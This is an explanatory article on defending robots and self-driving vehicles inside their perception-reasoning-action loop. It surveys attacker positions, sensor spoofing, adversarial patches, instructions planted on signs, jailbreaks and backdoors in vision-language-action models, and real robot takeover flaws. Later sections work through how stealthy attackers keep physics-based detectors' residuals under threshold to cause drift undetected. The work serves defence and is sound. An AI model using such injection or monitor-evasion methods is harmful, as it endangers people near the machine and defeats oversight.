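# Defence inside the perception-reasoning-action loop of robots and vehicles

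## How robots and vehicles sense, decide and act, and where attackers can reach them

A robot or self-driving vehicle operates in a repeated cycle called the perception-reasoning-action loop, or simply the loop. Its sensors measure the surroundings, its software decides what to do next, its motors carry out the decision, and the sensors then measure the result. Conventional security uses logins, encryption and network filters at the edge of the software to guard the data and commands entering and leaving it. An in-loop defence adds to this protection by reading the loop's own signals while the machine runs, and it can change the machine's next action before harm occurs. What it can do depends heavily on how the machine divides up its work and how fast each part runs.

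### From sense-plan-act to layered control

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers assumed that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts that ran strictly in order. A sensing system turned raw readings, usually from sonar or a camera, into a model of the world. A planner used that model to plan how to reach a goal, and an execution system issued the plan's actions. This scheme became known as sense-plan-act. Its weakness was that planning was slow, so a robot that waited for its planner ended up acting on an outdated model of its surroundings. Lecture notes from Stanford University describe planning as a computational bottleneck that held up the controller.

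In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), Brooks instead stacked layers of modules that all ran at once. Each layer added a level of competence, and the lower layers kept working as he added higher ones. The bottom layer might only avoid objects, the next might wander, and a third might explore. Each layer connected sensors to motors with no central model of the world in between. These reactive robots responded quickly, but they had little memory and no ready way to plan a long task or follow instructions in natural language.

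By the 1990s, hybrid designs had combined the two approaches. A fast layer mapped sensor readings directly to motor commands, a middle layer sequenced routine activities, and a planner at the top ran slowly enough that the world could change before it finished. Most designs still place slow planning above fast reflexes, so a security check attached to the slow layer can intervene only as fast as that layer runs.

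### A modular stack and a single network

Self-driving software often handles sensing, deciding and acting in separate components. One example is Autoware, an open-source driving platform that TIER IV originally developed. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes how Autoware's perception component processes raw sensor data into a world model. This is the state estimate, the machine's current estimate of its own position and motion and of the objects around it. A planning component uses the estimate to compute a trajectory, a series of waypoints towards the goal. A controller converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration, which the vehicle's actuators apply.

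*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) shows two chains running in parallel. One locates the vehicle, the other detects and tracks objects, and they meet only at planning. The chains fuse readings with different timestamps, so the planner may combine a position from one instant with an obstacle detected at another.

Many of these programs run on timers. According to Autoware's *Task scheduling*, a typical program runs at a fixed interval, reading the newest messages, computing its output and publishing it. The controller therefore does not wait for perception to finish. It uses the newest available trajectory, even if the sensor readings behind it are old. Because the programs exchange messages over shared channels, a separate program can read the object list or the planned trajectory while the vehicle is moving, and could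 check the data at each of these points.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions, which removes most of the interfaces between sensing, deciding and acting. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) divides the model into a visual encoder, which turns images into numerical features; a language backbone, which combines those features with the instruction; and an action decoder, which produces motor commands. The model is a conditional distribution π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l), where aₜ is the action at time t, o₁…oₜ are the observations so far (images and, in some systems, joint positions), and l is the instruction. Most VLAs learn this distribution by imitating recorded demonstrations.

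Such a network doesn't output a list of objects or a route with waypoints unless the designer adds that output. An outside check can examine the images, the instruction and the proposed motion, but not whatever served as a plan, which stays in the network's internal features.

Many VLAs also predict an action chunk, a short run of future motions, from a single observation. The robot carries out the whole run before the network processes another image. Li, Yin and colleagues call this interval a visual "blind spot". The robot may still use its joint sensors to correct the arm's position during a chunk, but a person's hand that enters the workspace just after the last image will not affect the motion until the network processes the next image.

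### Slow reasoning above fast control

Designers accept these gaps because large models are slow. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene (which objects are present, roughly where they are, and what the task requires) changes about once a second, while reactive control needs 20 to 50 updates a second. Most VLAs still rerun the large model every time they replan, which limits the speed of the rest of the system.

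One solution is to split the work between a slow network and a fast one. *Helix*, from the humanoid robot company Figure, puts a vision-language model above a faster network that drives the joints. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network below these for balance and contact. *NebulaVLA* (2026) uses a milder version of this split for robot arms. The alternative is a single network that issues motions in chunks of eight, as in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how VLAs cope with hardware changes. *VOLT* (2026), which examines how much faster a robot can move than its human demonstrations, found that sensor delays add to the policy's computing time.

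| Part of the loop | Nominal rate | Time between updates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | often at most 60 frames a second | 17 ms or more | *VOLT* |
| Object detection and tracking, road vehicle | 10 Hz | 100 ms | Yano and Azumi |
| Planning, road vehicle | a setting that varies by vehicle | varies | Autoware |
| Steering and speed control, road vehicle | about 33 Hz | 30 ms | Yano and Azumi |
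| New chunk from a single-network VLA, arm at 20 motions a second | 2.5 Hz | 400 ms | *LIBERO-RIG* |
| Slow planner over fast controller, arm | about 10 Hz over about 20 Hz | 100 ms over 50 ms | *NebulaVLA* |
| Scene and language model, humanoid | 7–9 Hz | 110–140 ms | Figure |
| Joint targets, humanoid | 200 Hz | 5 ms | Figure |
| Balance and contact, humanoid | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | Figure |

The humanoid figures come from the company itself, and nominal rates are generally faster than what machines achieve. *ADPerf* (2025) ran Autoware in a simulator and found that obstacle detection took 128.1 ms on average, longer than the 100 ms timer in the table. It also found that 6.8% of frames were dropped from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), each prediction gives a small robot arm ten motions, which should take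 about 333 ms at the intended rate of 30 a second. In bench measurements, the arm ran 18.5 to 19.9 motions a second, so ten motions took just over half a second.

Stale information can degrade a robot's performance even without an attack. When Yang and colleagues took a policy trained on fresh context and let its large model refresh that context only every two seconds, success on one set of simulated tabletop tasks fell to 61.4%. Training the policy on deliberately stale context brought success back to 95.5%. *LIBERO-RIG* reports a similar sensitivity in π0.5, a widely used VLA. At 100 control steps a second, its success rate was 0.929 when it replanned often and 0.490 when it had to finish every chunk of actions before replanning. Any defence that slows the loop therefore risks lowering performance.

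The examples from here on use two imagined machines. The first is a small road vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a modular stack that runs entirely on board. It travels 30 cm between control updates and a metre between perception updates, or nearly 1.3 m at the detection delay that *ADPerf* measured. The second is a household arm with one camera overhead and another at the wrist. Its planner is a language model that turns a goal into a sequence of steps, so "clear the table" becomes a list of things to pick up and put down. A VLA then carries out each step in chunks of ten motions. As in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, the VLA runs on a remote computer, so the arm's loop includes a network connection.

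### Accidents, adversaries and the software edge

Engineers have traditionally treated safety and security as separate jobs. Safety deals with accidents and faults, such as a worn part, a software bug or a reflection off a wet road, while security deals with people who want the machine to go wrong. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that Chinese has a single word for both.

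An accident and an attack can produce the same false reading. Suppose a vehicle's lidar reports an obstacle on an empty road and the vehicle brakes hard. The cause could be a stray reflection or a laser that somebody aimed at the sensor. In either case, the planner receives the same data and the car behind has the same distance to stop.

Unlike attacks, reflections are not timed or adjusted to cause harm. They do not become more frequent when a lorry is following too closely, or change shape after a filter catches one. An engineer can therefore estimate how often they occur and argue that two independent sensors will rarely fail together. That argument is much weaker against an attacker, who chooses the moment and may target both sensors. A mechanism with an excellent record against faults may therefore be untested against attacks.

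Defences against attackers are usually placed at the software edge, the points where data and commands enter or leave the machine's software, such as a wireless link, an update channel or a connection to a cloud service. Authentication checks that a person or program is who it claims to be. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, network filters drop unapproved connections, and signed updates let the machine reject software that did not come from its maker. Feng and colleagues also list secure boot, which checks the machine's software as it starts, and authenticated middleware, which makes programs on the robot prove their identity before they exchange messages. These measures can establish who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. The argument for in-loop defence starts from the fact that they cannot establish whether the message accurately describes the machine's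 surroundings.

### Four positions for an attacker

An attacker on the network tries to read, alter or forge messages between the machine and other computers, or among the machine's own programs. Feng and colleagues describe an attack in which an unauthenticated program joins the robot's messaging system, the robot executes a forged speed command, and a motor leaves its safe operating range. The household arm is more exposed to network attackers than the vehicle because its motion commands cross a network several times a second.

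An attacker can act through the physical surroundings without any access to the software. Light, sound, radio signals or a printed pattern can be enough to feed false information through the system's own sensors while they work as designed. Anyone beside the road could attack the vehicle this way, and a visitor or whoever printed the label on a parcel could attack the arm.

Attackers can tamper with a robot's models and data through the supply chain, long before the machine is switched on. Robot models learn from large, pooled collections of demonstrations. Li, Yin and colleagues describe one with about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and warn that a small fraction of poisoned examples can plant hidden behaviour without affecting ordinary performance. After the sale, attackers can tamper in a similar way through a compromised update channel. The harm can occur long after the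 tampering and far from where it happened.

The last position is control of an onboard component, such as a camera driver, a motor controller or a single program. The component may already hold valid credentials. An attacker in this position can make the wheels turn the wrong way even when everything upstream of the component works correctly. Feng and colleagues point to weaknesses in robot controllers that let an attacker bypass the perception and planning software by injecting or modifying commands.

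*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers to sort attacks by the stage they hit. It stresses that early errors spread to later stages, as when a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning and then to a dangerous action. Five types of attack matter most for robots and vehicles.

- Sensor spoofing makes a working sensor report something false by acting on the signal it receives.
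- An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that causes a vision model to misidentify an object or miss it entirely.
- Instructions placed in the scene are words on a sign, label or screen that a language model treats as a command from its user.
- A jailbreak is a request worded so that a language model goes along with something its safety training should have made it refuse.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears.

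Attackers must prepare a backdoor before deployment, but they can begin the other four on a machine already at work. The trigger need not look suspicious. Li, Yin and colleagues describe research in which an ordinary object in the camera's view triggered the backdoor, and other work in which the arm's starting posture did.

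## What counts as a defence inside the loop, and the argument for it

All five of these attacks can work on a machine whose logins, encryption and signed updates are in perfect order, so a defence against them has to examine what the loop is doing. To count as an in-loop defence, a mechanism must pass three tests:

1. It reads the content of signals in the running loop, such as sensor readings, the state estimate, a plan or a proposed motion.
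2. It reaches a verdict before the harm occurs.
3. It can change the machine's next action, for example by blocking it, slowing it down or handing control to a simpler controller.

The time limit in the second test depends on the harm. A check on the household arm's plan can take a second or two, because the arm has not yet moved. A check on each of the vehicle's steering commands has to finish within the 30 ms between control updates.

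Four familiar security measures fail at least one test.

| Measure | Reads the running loop? | Decides before harm? | Can change the next action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge controls | No, they check the sender and whether anyone altered the message | Yes | Only by refusing a message |
| Adversarial training (training a model on examples of attacks) | No, it ends before deployment | No verdict while the machine runs | No |
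| Testing before release | No | Finds some flaws early, but does not judge live actions | No |
| Fleet monitoring | Yes, through data sent to a remote centre | Rarely, for a collision | Usually it only alerts people |

Commercial products often combine several of these. The robot-security company VicOne advertises "runtime guardrails" and an operations centre that monitors robots in the field. A guardrail that can block a motion may pass all three tests, but an operations centre that investigates unexpected behaviour will usually be too late to prevent a crash.

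### Hard cases

Suppose the arm's overhead camera attaches a cryptographic signature to every image. The arm checks each signature quickly and discards any image that fails, which affects its next motion. The check still fails the first test because it doesn't depend on what the image shows, so a signed picture of a decoy passes as easily as one of a real cup. A rule that halts the arm when its newest image is more than a second old would qualify because the image's age is a fact about the running loop.

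Whether a text classifier in front of the planner counts as a defence inside the loop depends on what it reads and when it runs. If it reads only the user's typed request, its output is the same whatever the arm is holding and whoever is standing nearby, so it is another filter at the edge. If it runs every time the planner does, and also reads the words that the cameras pick up from labels and screens, it passes all three tests, though it still checks words and not motion. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, argue that looking for malicious sentences is not enough. The words "turn left" on a sign are harmless as text, so the robot must check whether the sign has the authority to steer it.

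A vision model trained on attacks does not by itself count as an in-loop defence, even though it runs inside the loop and influences every action, because it never checks whether something is wrong. It only detects objects, perhaps more reliably than before, and if a new kind of patch fools it, nothing else in the machine reacts. Liu and colleagues list low overhead at run time among the advantages of this sort of hardening, but warn that nobody can train for every attack in advance. The model could become part of an in-loop defence if it also estimated its own uncertainty and the vehicle slowed down when that estimate rose.

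An emergency-stop button can halt the motors but cannot detect danger, so a person has to notice the danger and decide to press the button in time. That may be possible beside a slow robot arm, but it is much less likely over a video link to a moving vehicle. An attacker may also be able to trigger the emergency stop. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could reach the control system without a login and send commands, including the emergency stop.

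A monitor that only logs may detect an attack within milliseconds, but its log helps an investigator afterwards and has no effect on the robot. Connecting the monitor's alarm to the controller would make it an in-loop defence, but every false alarm would then interrupt the robot's work.

### An authenticated channel can carry false content

The first of four premises in the argument for in-loop defence is that an attacker can disrupt a robot or vehicle through its sensors, without breaking into its software. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from earlier research. Counterfeit satellite signals can pull a drone off course. Sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency can make it report motion that isn't happening, and a laser can put coloured stripes across a camera image and disrupt the recognition of traffic lights.

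Raghavan and Schneier (2025) make a more general version of the argument in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of decision-making that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. By completing the loop faster than an opponent, a pilot could act on current information while the opponent was still reacting to earlier events. Raghavan and Schneier argue that an AI agent has its adversary inside its own loop, because it has to observe sources that other people control in order to be useful. Speed doesn't protect the agent, since a faster agent only acts sooner on whatever the attacker has supplied. Language models make the problem worse because they take in instructions and data together, with no reliable way to mark which words carry authority.

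Most of Raghavan and Schneier's examples are software agents that read the web, and their argument applies only partly to robots. They note that physics protected Boyd's pilots, because a radar return is hard to fake, whereas text can contain any claim. Even so, they add, stealth and jamming were among the most successful attacks on radar. Fooling the vehicle's lidar takes suitable equipment and a line of sight, while putting an instruction in front of the arm's planner takes only a printer. The premise holds for both machines, but the arm is much easier to attack. The physical constraints that make the lidar attack harder also give a defender something to check.

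Raghavan and Schneier think integrity has to be part of the architecture, and they don't conclude that designers should add more checks to existing agents. They suggest that using a second model to guard the first doubles the attack surface. This is a good reason to be wary of a language model that supervises another language model, but a much weaker reason to be wary of a speed limit that takes a few lines of code.

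### The danger of an action depends on the physical state

Ma and colleagues use a standard equation from control theory, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). Here sₜ is the physical state at time t, including the machine's position, its speed and what it is touching; aₜ is the action; and f describes how the state changes. A checker that receives only the action, or only the instruction behind it, lacks the physical state it needs to predict the outcome. For example, hard braking is safe on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind.

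Ma and colleagues organise their survey around four insights, two of which support this premise. One is that a decision can make sense in language and still be physically unsafe. "Quickly grasp a fragile glass" is a reasonable request, but the glass may slip because the movement takes more acceleration than friction can hold. The other is that the same action can have different consequences in different physical states. They conclude that checking an action once, before execution, is "fundamentally insufficient".

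Fixed limits are inadequate as the only check, but they are still useful. Some requests are dangerous in any state, and a cap on joint speed works without any information about the room. Such limits are easy to implement and hard to dispute. Their weakness is that they must be set for the worst case. A speed that is safe with a toddler beside the arm would make clearing the table very slow in an empty kitchen. A check that accounts for whether anyone is nearby can let the arm move faster when it is alone.

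A more serious difficulty is that this premise is in tension with the previous one. If the danger depends on the state, the check needs a state estimate, which an attacker may have falsified. If a spoofing attack removes a real obstacle from the vehicle's object list, a safety check that reads the same list will approve a plan that hits the obstacle. Liu and colleagues make this point about plan verifiers, which can work flawlessly and still give false assurance when the state they use is forged. An in-loop check against spoofing therefore needs some evidence from a source the attacker does not control.

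### Motion can follow an input before outsiders can respond

If a remote operator needs five seconds to notice an alert and react, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second will have travelled 50 metres by then. This delay is the simplest premise in the argument for putting the defence inside the loop, and it is convincing for collisions.

The argument for defence inside the loop is less convincing for slow harms. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* describes a hypothetical attacker who reprograms a warehouse robot to put the wrong medicines in correctly labelled containers. The harm builds up over many packages, and a pharmacist who checks samples could catch the error before patients take the medicine. Fleet monitoring might do better than a check running on the robot, because it can compare one machine's behaviour with that of hundreds of others.

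Speed also limits the defence. Raghavan and Schneier say that a designer can make a system any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. Ma and colleagues warn that high-frequency control loops leave no time for complex auditors to run, so an attacker could spread the harm over many small movements that each look harmless.

These warnings apply mainly to large models. Comparing a proposed speed with a limit takes very little computation, so a designer can run that check on every control update and reserve a large model for the slower planning stage. The difficult cases are harms that happen quickly and that only sophisticated reasoning could recognise. For example, an arm can tip a full kettle over someone while staying within every speed limit.

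Ma and colleagues also argue, more radically, that attackers can hide a trigger cryptographically in the surroundings, so that creating it is easy but detecting it is computationally intractable. If so, no filter on the robot's inputs would be reliable. But a check on motion only has to recognise a dangerous movement, such as the arm swinging towards somebody's head, and doesn't have to find the trigger that caused it. Ma and colleagues recommend combining lightweight monitors on the running machine with verification done beforehand.

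### Errors compound round the loop

Ma and colleagues also point out that small errors in perception can grow as they pass through planning and control, partly because the components seldom pass on how uncertain their outputs are. A robot may then act on a doubtful reading as if it were certain, when it should slow down or look again. They add that actions that are safe individually can combine into a dangerous sequence.

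Engineers build feedback loops to correct errors, so the premise cannot always be true. If a gust pushes the vehicle 10 cm to the left, the next position reading shows the error and the controller steers back.

The correction fails when the measurement is false. Let x be the vehicle's true distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose an attacker makes the sensors report x + b. The controller steers until the reported distance is zero, which happens when x = −b. If b is half a metre, the controller steers the vehicle half a metre off centre and keeps it there. Correction can also come too late, as when a VLA finishes an action chunk before processing another image. Liu and colleagues describe an attack called SilentDrift, in which slight deviations in a robot's motions accumulate over a long task.

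Errors compound when feedback is false, late or missing, and an attacker can deliberately create those conditions. This is a reason to check throughout a task rather than only at the start. A simple monitor that judges each motion separately could approve every step of a slow drift, so a monitor needs some memory of where the robot has been and where it should be going. A monitor that checks only motion also cannot judge the goal. As Ma and colleagues note, a controller can satisfy all its safety constraints while carrying out a harmful plan.

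Much of the research behind the four insights concerns robots that fail without being attacked, because a grasp slips, an object is hidden or a part is worn. It makes a good case for in-loop checks as a safety measure. Justifying them as a security measure also requires evidence that attackers can cause such failures, which research on sensor spoofing provides.

### The break-ins on record came through the edge

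The most awkward evidence for this argument comes from robots that researchers have taken over. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree, all of which accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cyber security agency, an attacker could hide a command in those settings and have the robot run it as root, with full control of the operating system. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that an infected robot could then attack others within Bluetooth range. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that a separate analysis of the G1 by the security company Alias Robotics found the same built-in encryption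 key in every unit.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two ways to run code on the Go2. One gave root access through a message channel that required no authentication, and the other tampered with preprogrammed actions stored in the robot's phone app. In August 2026, Laflamme published an attack on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. The robot accepted Bluetooth setup messages from anyone nearby, and a Unitree cloud service gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Combined with other bugs, these flaws gave him control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree corrected the cloud service in July and released firmware on 1 September that should block the attack, although Laflamme had not tested it.

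These attacks relied on missing authentication, shared keys and unchecked input, which are ordinary failures in software's external interfaces. None used a spoofed sensor or an adversarial patch. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes another such failure, in which poor access controls on the manufacturer's servers let an engineer gain control of 6,700 robot vacuums in February 2026. If the manufacturer of the 2025 G1 could have afforded only one improvement, it should have spent the money on the robot's Bluetooth setup.

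Such attacks are also becoming easier. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that generative AI tools can now automate robot hacking that once required deep knowledge of the systems. Yet 46 of the 61 defences that Liu and colleagues catalogued covered the interface where a model's decisions become actions, and only two covered the robot's internal messaging, networks and external services.

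Public records of robot security flaws may underrepresent attacks on sensing. A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026 lists publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit the weaknesses in 79.1% of the 1,134 assessed records over a network or from nearby. But disclosure databases mostly collect flaws in particular products, so pointing a laser at a camera may not produce an entry. The Unitree cases were researchers' demonstrations, so they show what is possible but give little indication of what criminals prefer. This evidence strongly suggests that the edge of many robots is weak, but it does little to show that attacks on sensing are rare.

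An attacker with root access to the G1's movement computer could shut down a safety program running there, feed it false data, or send motor commands that bypass it. The World Economic Forum calls for limits enforced in hardware and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. These could keep working after such an attack if the attacker cannot reconfigure them.

### Which attackers an in-loop defence can stop

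Defence inside the loop adds most against attackers who work through the physical surroundings or jailbreak the system using a valid login, because defences at the system's edge do little to stop either. It still needs evidence or limits that the attacker has not corrupted.

A defence inside the loop protects only partly against a supply-chain attacker. Someone who poisons a model before its maker signs it has already got past the defences at the system's edge. A check on motion may catch a backdoor that makes a robot arm lunge, but it will probably miss one that makes the arm gently place bleach among the drinks. If the check and the model arrive in the same compromised update, the attacker may be able to disable both.

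Authentication and encryption are the first defence against an attacker on the network. If they fail and the attacker forges commands from the arm's remote VLA, a check on the arm can still block movement towards a person's hand. The check works only as long as the attacker cannot use network access to take control of the computer that runs it.

If an attacker already controls an onboard component, the value of a check inside the loop depends on which component it is. Comparison with other sensors may reveal a compromised camera driver, but a compromised motor controller can ignore any check that comes before it. A check that runs on the main computer can't be relied on if the attacker has root access to that computer. Protection then has to come from defences at the machine's edge that keep the attacker out, or from a separate device that can still stop the motors.

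## Comparing sensor readings with the motion that physics predicts

A spoofing check needs evidence the attacker does not control, and the laws of motion provide some. A small road vehicle cannot gain 5 m/s in a tenth of a second, whatever its speed sensor reports. A detector can use the commands the controller has just sent to predict the next reading, then flag a large mismatch. Engineers first used this method to find faulty sensors. If an attacker knows how the detector works, the method can limit how much damage false readings do per minute, but it seldom prevents the damage altogether.

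### From a prediction to a residual

The detector repeats four steps at every check:

1. It starts from the current state estimate and the latest command.
2. A motion model computes the state that should follow, and from that the reading the sensor should give.
3. The detector subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one. The difference is the residual.
4. A statistical test decides whether the residual is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to raise an alarm.

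For a speed sensor, the model can be a single equation. If v(k) is the speed at check k, a is the commanded acceleration and Δt is the time between checks, the predicted speed at the next check is v(k) + a·Δt. For a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, with a commanded acceleration of 1 m/s² and a detector that runs 10 times a second, the predicted speed is 10.1 m/s. If the sensor reports 10.75 m/s, the residual is 0.65 m/s.

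A model of a whole machine often has the same form, with lists of numbers in place of single ones. The equation x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) gives the next state from the current state x and the command u, and y(k) = Cx(k) gives the expected sensor readings. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, describes two ways to find the matrices A, B and C. An engineer can derive them from physical laws, as with a water tank whose level depends on what flows in and out. The other way, called system identification, is to fit them to recordings of the machine at work.

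Even on a healthy vehicle, headwinds, slopes and sensor noise make readings differ from the model's predictions. The problem is harder for the household arm because a simple model of its joints does not include the weight of whatever it picks up. When the arm lifts a full kettle, its joints may lag behind the prediction even though nobody is attacking. The detector has to tolerate errors of that size, so an attacker can go undetected by keeping the error in a false reading within that tolerance.

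The method also works only for readings that depend on the machine's own commands, such as wheel speed, joint angle and rate of turn. It cannot check a pedestrian's position, because the vehicle's commands do not determine where the pedestrian will step next.

### One large error or many small ones

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold. This one-shot test ignores earlier residuals, so an attacker can hold the error just below the threshold indefinitely. With a threshold of 0.7 m/s, for example, a constant speed error of 0.65 m/s never raises an alarm.

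A cumulative-sum test adds up residuals over time. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a common version:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + r(k) − δ)

Here r(k) is the absolute value of the residual, and S is a running total that starts at zero. At every check, the detector adds r(k) to S and subtracts a fixed allowance, δ. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, γ, and resets S to zero. The designer sets δ a little above the average r(k) in normal operation so that ordinary errors do not steadily increase S.

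With δ = 0.15 m/s, γ = 1.0, 10 checks a second and no noise, a residual of 0.65 m/s adds 0.5 to S at each check. Starting from 0, S reaches 0.5, 1.0 and then 1.5. The alarm comes at the third check, after about 0.3 seconds, because S must exceed the threshold and the second value only equals it.

A residual held at exactly 0.15 m/s adds nothing to S, so S stays at zero and never triggers an alarm. If the vehicle calculates its position from speed alone, its position error grows by 15 cm every second and reaches 9 m after a minute. The one-shot test in the earlier example would have allowed an error of 39 m in the same time.

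An attacker who knows the settings can do slightly better by first raising S to the alarm threshold. One residual of 1.15 m/s brings S to 1.0, which does not trigger an alarm, and the attacker then holds the residual at 0.15 m/s. This adds only 10 cm of displacement. Over a long attack, δ matters far more than γ. Doubling γ would add another 10 cm in total, while doubling δ would add another 9 m every minute.

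Noise limits how small the designer can make δ. If the noise follows a bell curve, its average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, and a δ below that makes S climb until it triggers a false alarm. A δ of 0.15 m/s therefore suits a sensor and model whose combined error has a standard deviation below about 0.19 m/s. A better sensor or a more accurate model allows a smaller δ, which reduces what a stealthy attacker can do.

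### When the attacked sensor corrects the prediction

The 9 m figure assumes that the predicted speed comes from the commands alone. In practice such a prediction soon goes wrong. If a slight slope changes the vehicle's acceleration by 0.02 m/s², the predicted speed is 1.2 m/s out after a minute. Designers therefore use each new reading to correct the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + a·Δt + L × residual

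This time the residual keeps its sign. The gain L sets how much of the residual the estimator uses to correct its estimate. A Kalman filter, the standard method, sets L by weighing sensor noise against model uncertainty.

The correction lets the attacker shift the prediction. Suppose L is 0.2 and the attacker always reports a speed 0.15 m/s above the current prediction. The residual never exceeds the allowance, so S stays at zero. But each false reading raises the estimate by 0.03 m/s, and the attacker then adds the next 0.15 m/s to a prediction that is already too high. The error in the speed estimate grows by 0.3 m/s every second.

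After 10 seconds, the estimate is 3 m/s too high, and a position calculated from it is off by about 15 m. The uncorrected prediction would have given a position error of 1.5 m. A controller trying to hold 10 m/s would by then have slowed the vehicle to 7 m/s, while the estimate stayed at 10 m/s. A smaller L would slow the attack, but errors caused by slopes and wind would also stay in the estimate longer.

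Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse zero-alarm attacks, in which the attacker keeps the detector's statistic at or below its threshold for the whole attack. They assume the attacker knows the model, the Kalman filter and the detector's settings, reads every sensor in real time and can replace every reading. Few real attackers would have all this knowledge and access, but assuming it gives an upper limit on the damage.

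Let e be the error in the state estimate. Without an attack, and ignoring noise, it follows e(k+1) = (F − LC)e(k), where F describes how the machine's state changes by itself and LC is the correction from the sensors. The attacker chooses readings that cancel this correction and add a small push, so the error follows e(k+1) = Fe(k) + push. The sensors no longer correct the estimate, and how the error changes from then on depends on the machine's own dynamics.

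In an unstable machine, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, the error can grow without limit and never trigger the detector's alarm. The error stays bounded in a stable machine, such as a chemical reactor that settles back after a disturbance. A vehicle's position in its lane is a borderline case. No physical force pulls the vehicle back to the centre, so it drifts steadily under a constant push.

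For stable systems, Murguia and Ruths compare the long-run error bounds under the two kinds of test. The bound for the one-shot test is √(α/b) times the bound for the cumulative test, where α is the one-shot threshold and b is the cumulative test's allowance, both measured on the squared residual after scaling for noise. The cumulative test's threshold does not appear in this ratio because its effect fades with time. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, the ratio was 1.28. They also say that with two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the one-shot bound is at least twice as large, but their formula gives a ratio of about 1.5 to 2.1, which still favours the cumulative test.

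Another advantage is that an attacker must know the current value of S to raise it to just below the threshold at the start of an attack, and the detector never sends that value over the network. An attacker who does not know S can still hold each residual at the allowance, which causes most of the long-run damage.

### Judging a detector by the damage it allows

The reactor simulation used a false-alarm rate of 2%. At 10 checks a second, that would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average, and even a rate of 0.1% would produce one every 100 seconds. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the expected time between false alarms, which an operator can interpret without knowing how often the detector runs.

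They also reject the usual measure of success, the share of attacks that a detector catches. An attacker who knows the threshold will keep the attack below it, and if the engineer lowers the threshold, the attacker will design a gentler attack. Every detector then catches 0% of attacks, even one that limits the attacker to almost no harm. Crude test attacks create the opposite problem, because almost any detector can catch close to 100% of them.

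Urbina and colleagues measure how far an undetected attacker can push a chosen quantity per unit of time, rather than the detection rate. They plot this against the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. The cumulative test in the vehicle example allows 9 m of deviation a minute, but an engineer can't judge that figure without also knowing how often false alarms would stop the vehicle.

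Their experiments in a room-sized water-treatment plant show why the choice of measure matters. The cumulative test caught every simple attack they tried on the plant's acidity control. But a detector with a linear model let stealthy attacks push the water below pH 5, acidic enough to damage pipes and filters, in under three minutes. A more detailed non-linear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model they tried could prevent it indefinitely.

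The results were better for a tank whose level followed a simple, accurate equation. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, so the inlet stayed open too long. A 30 cm gap between the real and reported levels was enough to make the tank overflow. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted about 40 minutes on average. The one-shot test prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test prevented it with 170 minutes between false alarms. That interval is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, but the difference between the two tests was large.

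Their review found that most earlier research had used one-shot tests. The cumulative test did better in the plant, in data from a large working water utility and in power-grid simulations, except at some simulation settings where false alarms came every few seconds.

The grid simulations also tested attacks on actuators, the parts that carry out commands. These attacks caused a lasting deviation when the controller responded only to the current error. A controller that also responded to the error accumulated over time gradually cancelled the attack, and the attacker eventually had to stop pushing to remain undetected, though the temporary deviation could still be large. Attacks on sensors had the same lasting effect with either controller, just as a false position reading takes the vehicle off centre however well its controller works.

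Urbina and colleagues also describe an attacker whom no detector of this kind can catch. Someone who controls every sensor and actuator can drive the machine into any state while reporting exactly the readings that the model predicts, so the residual contains only ordinary noise.

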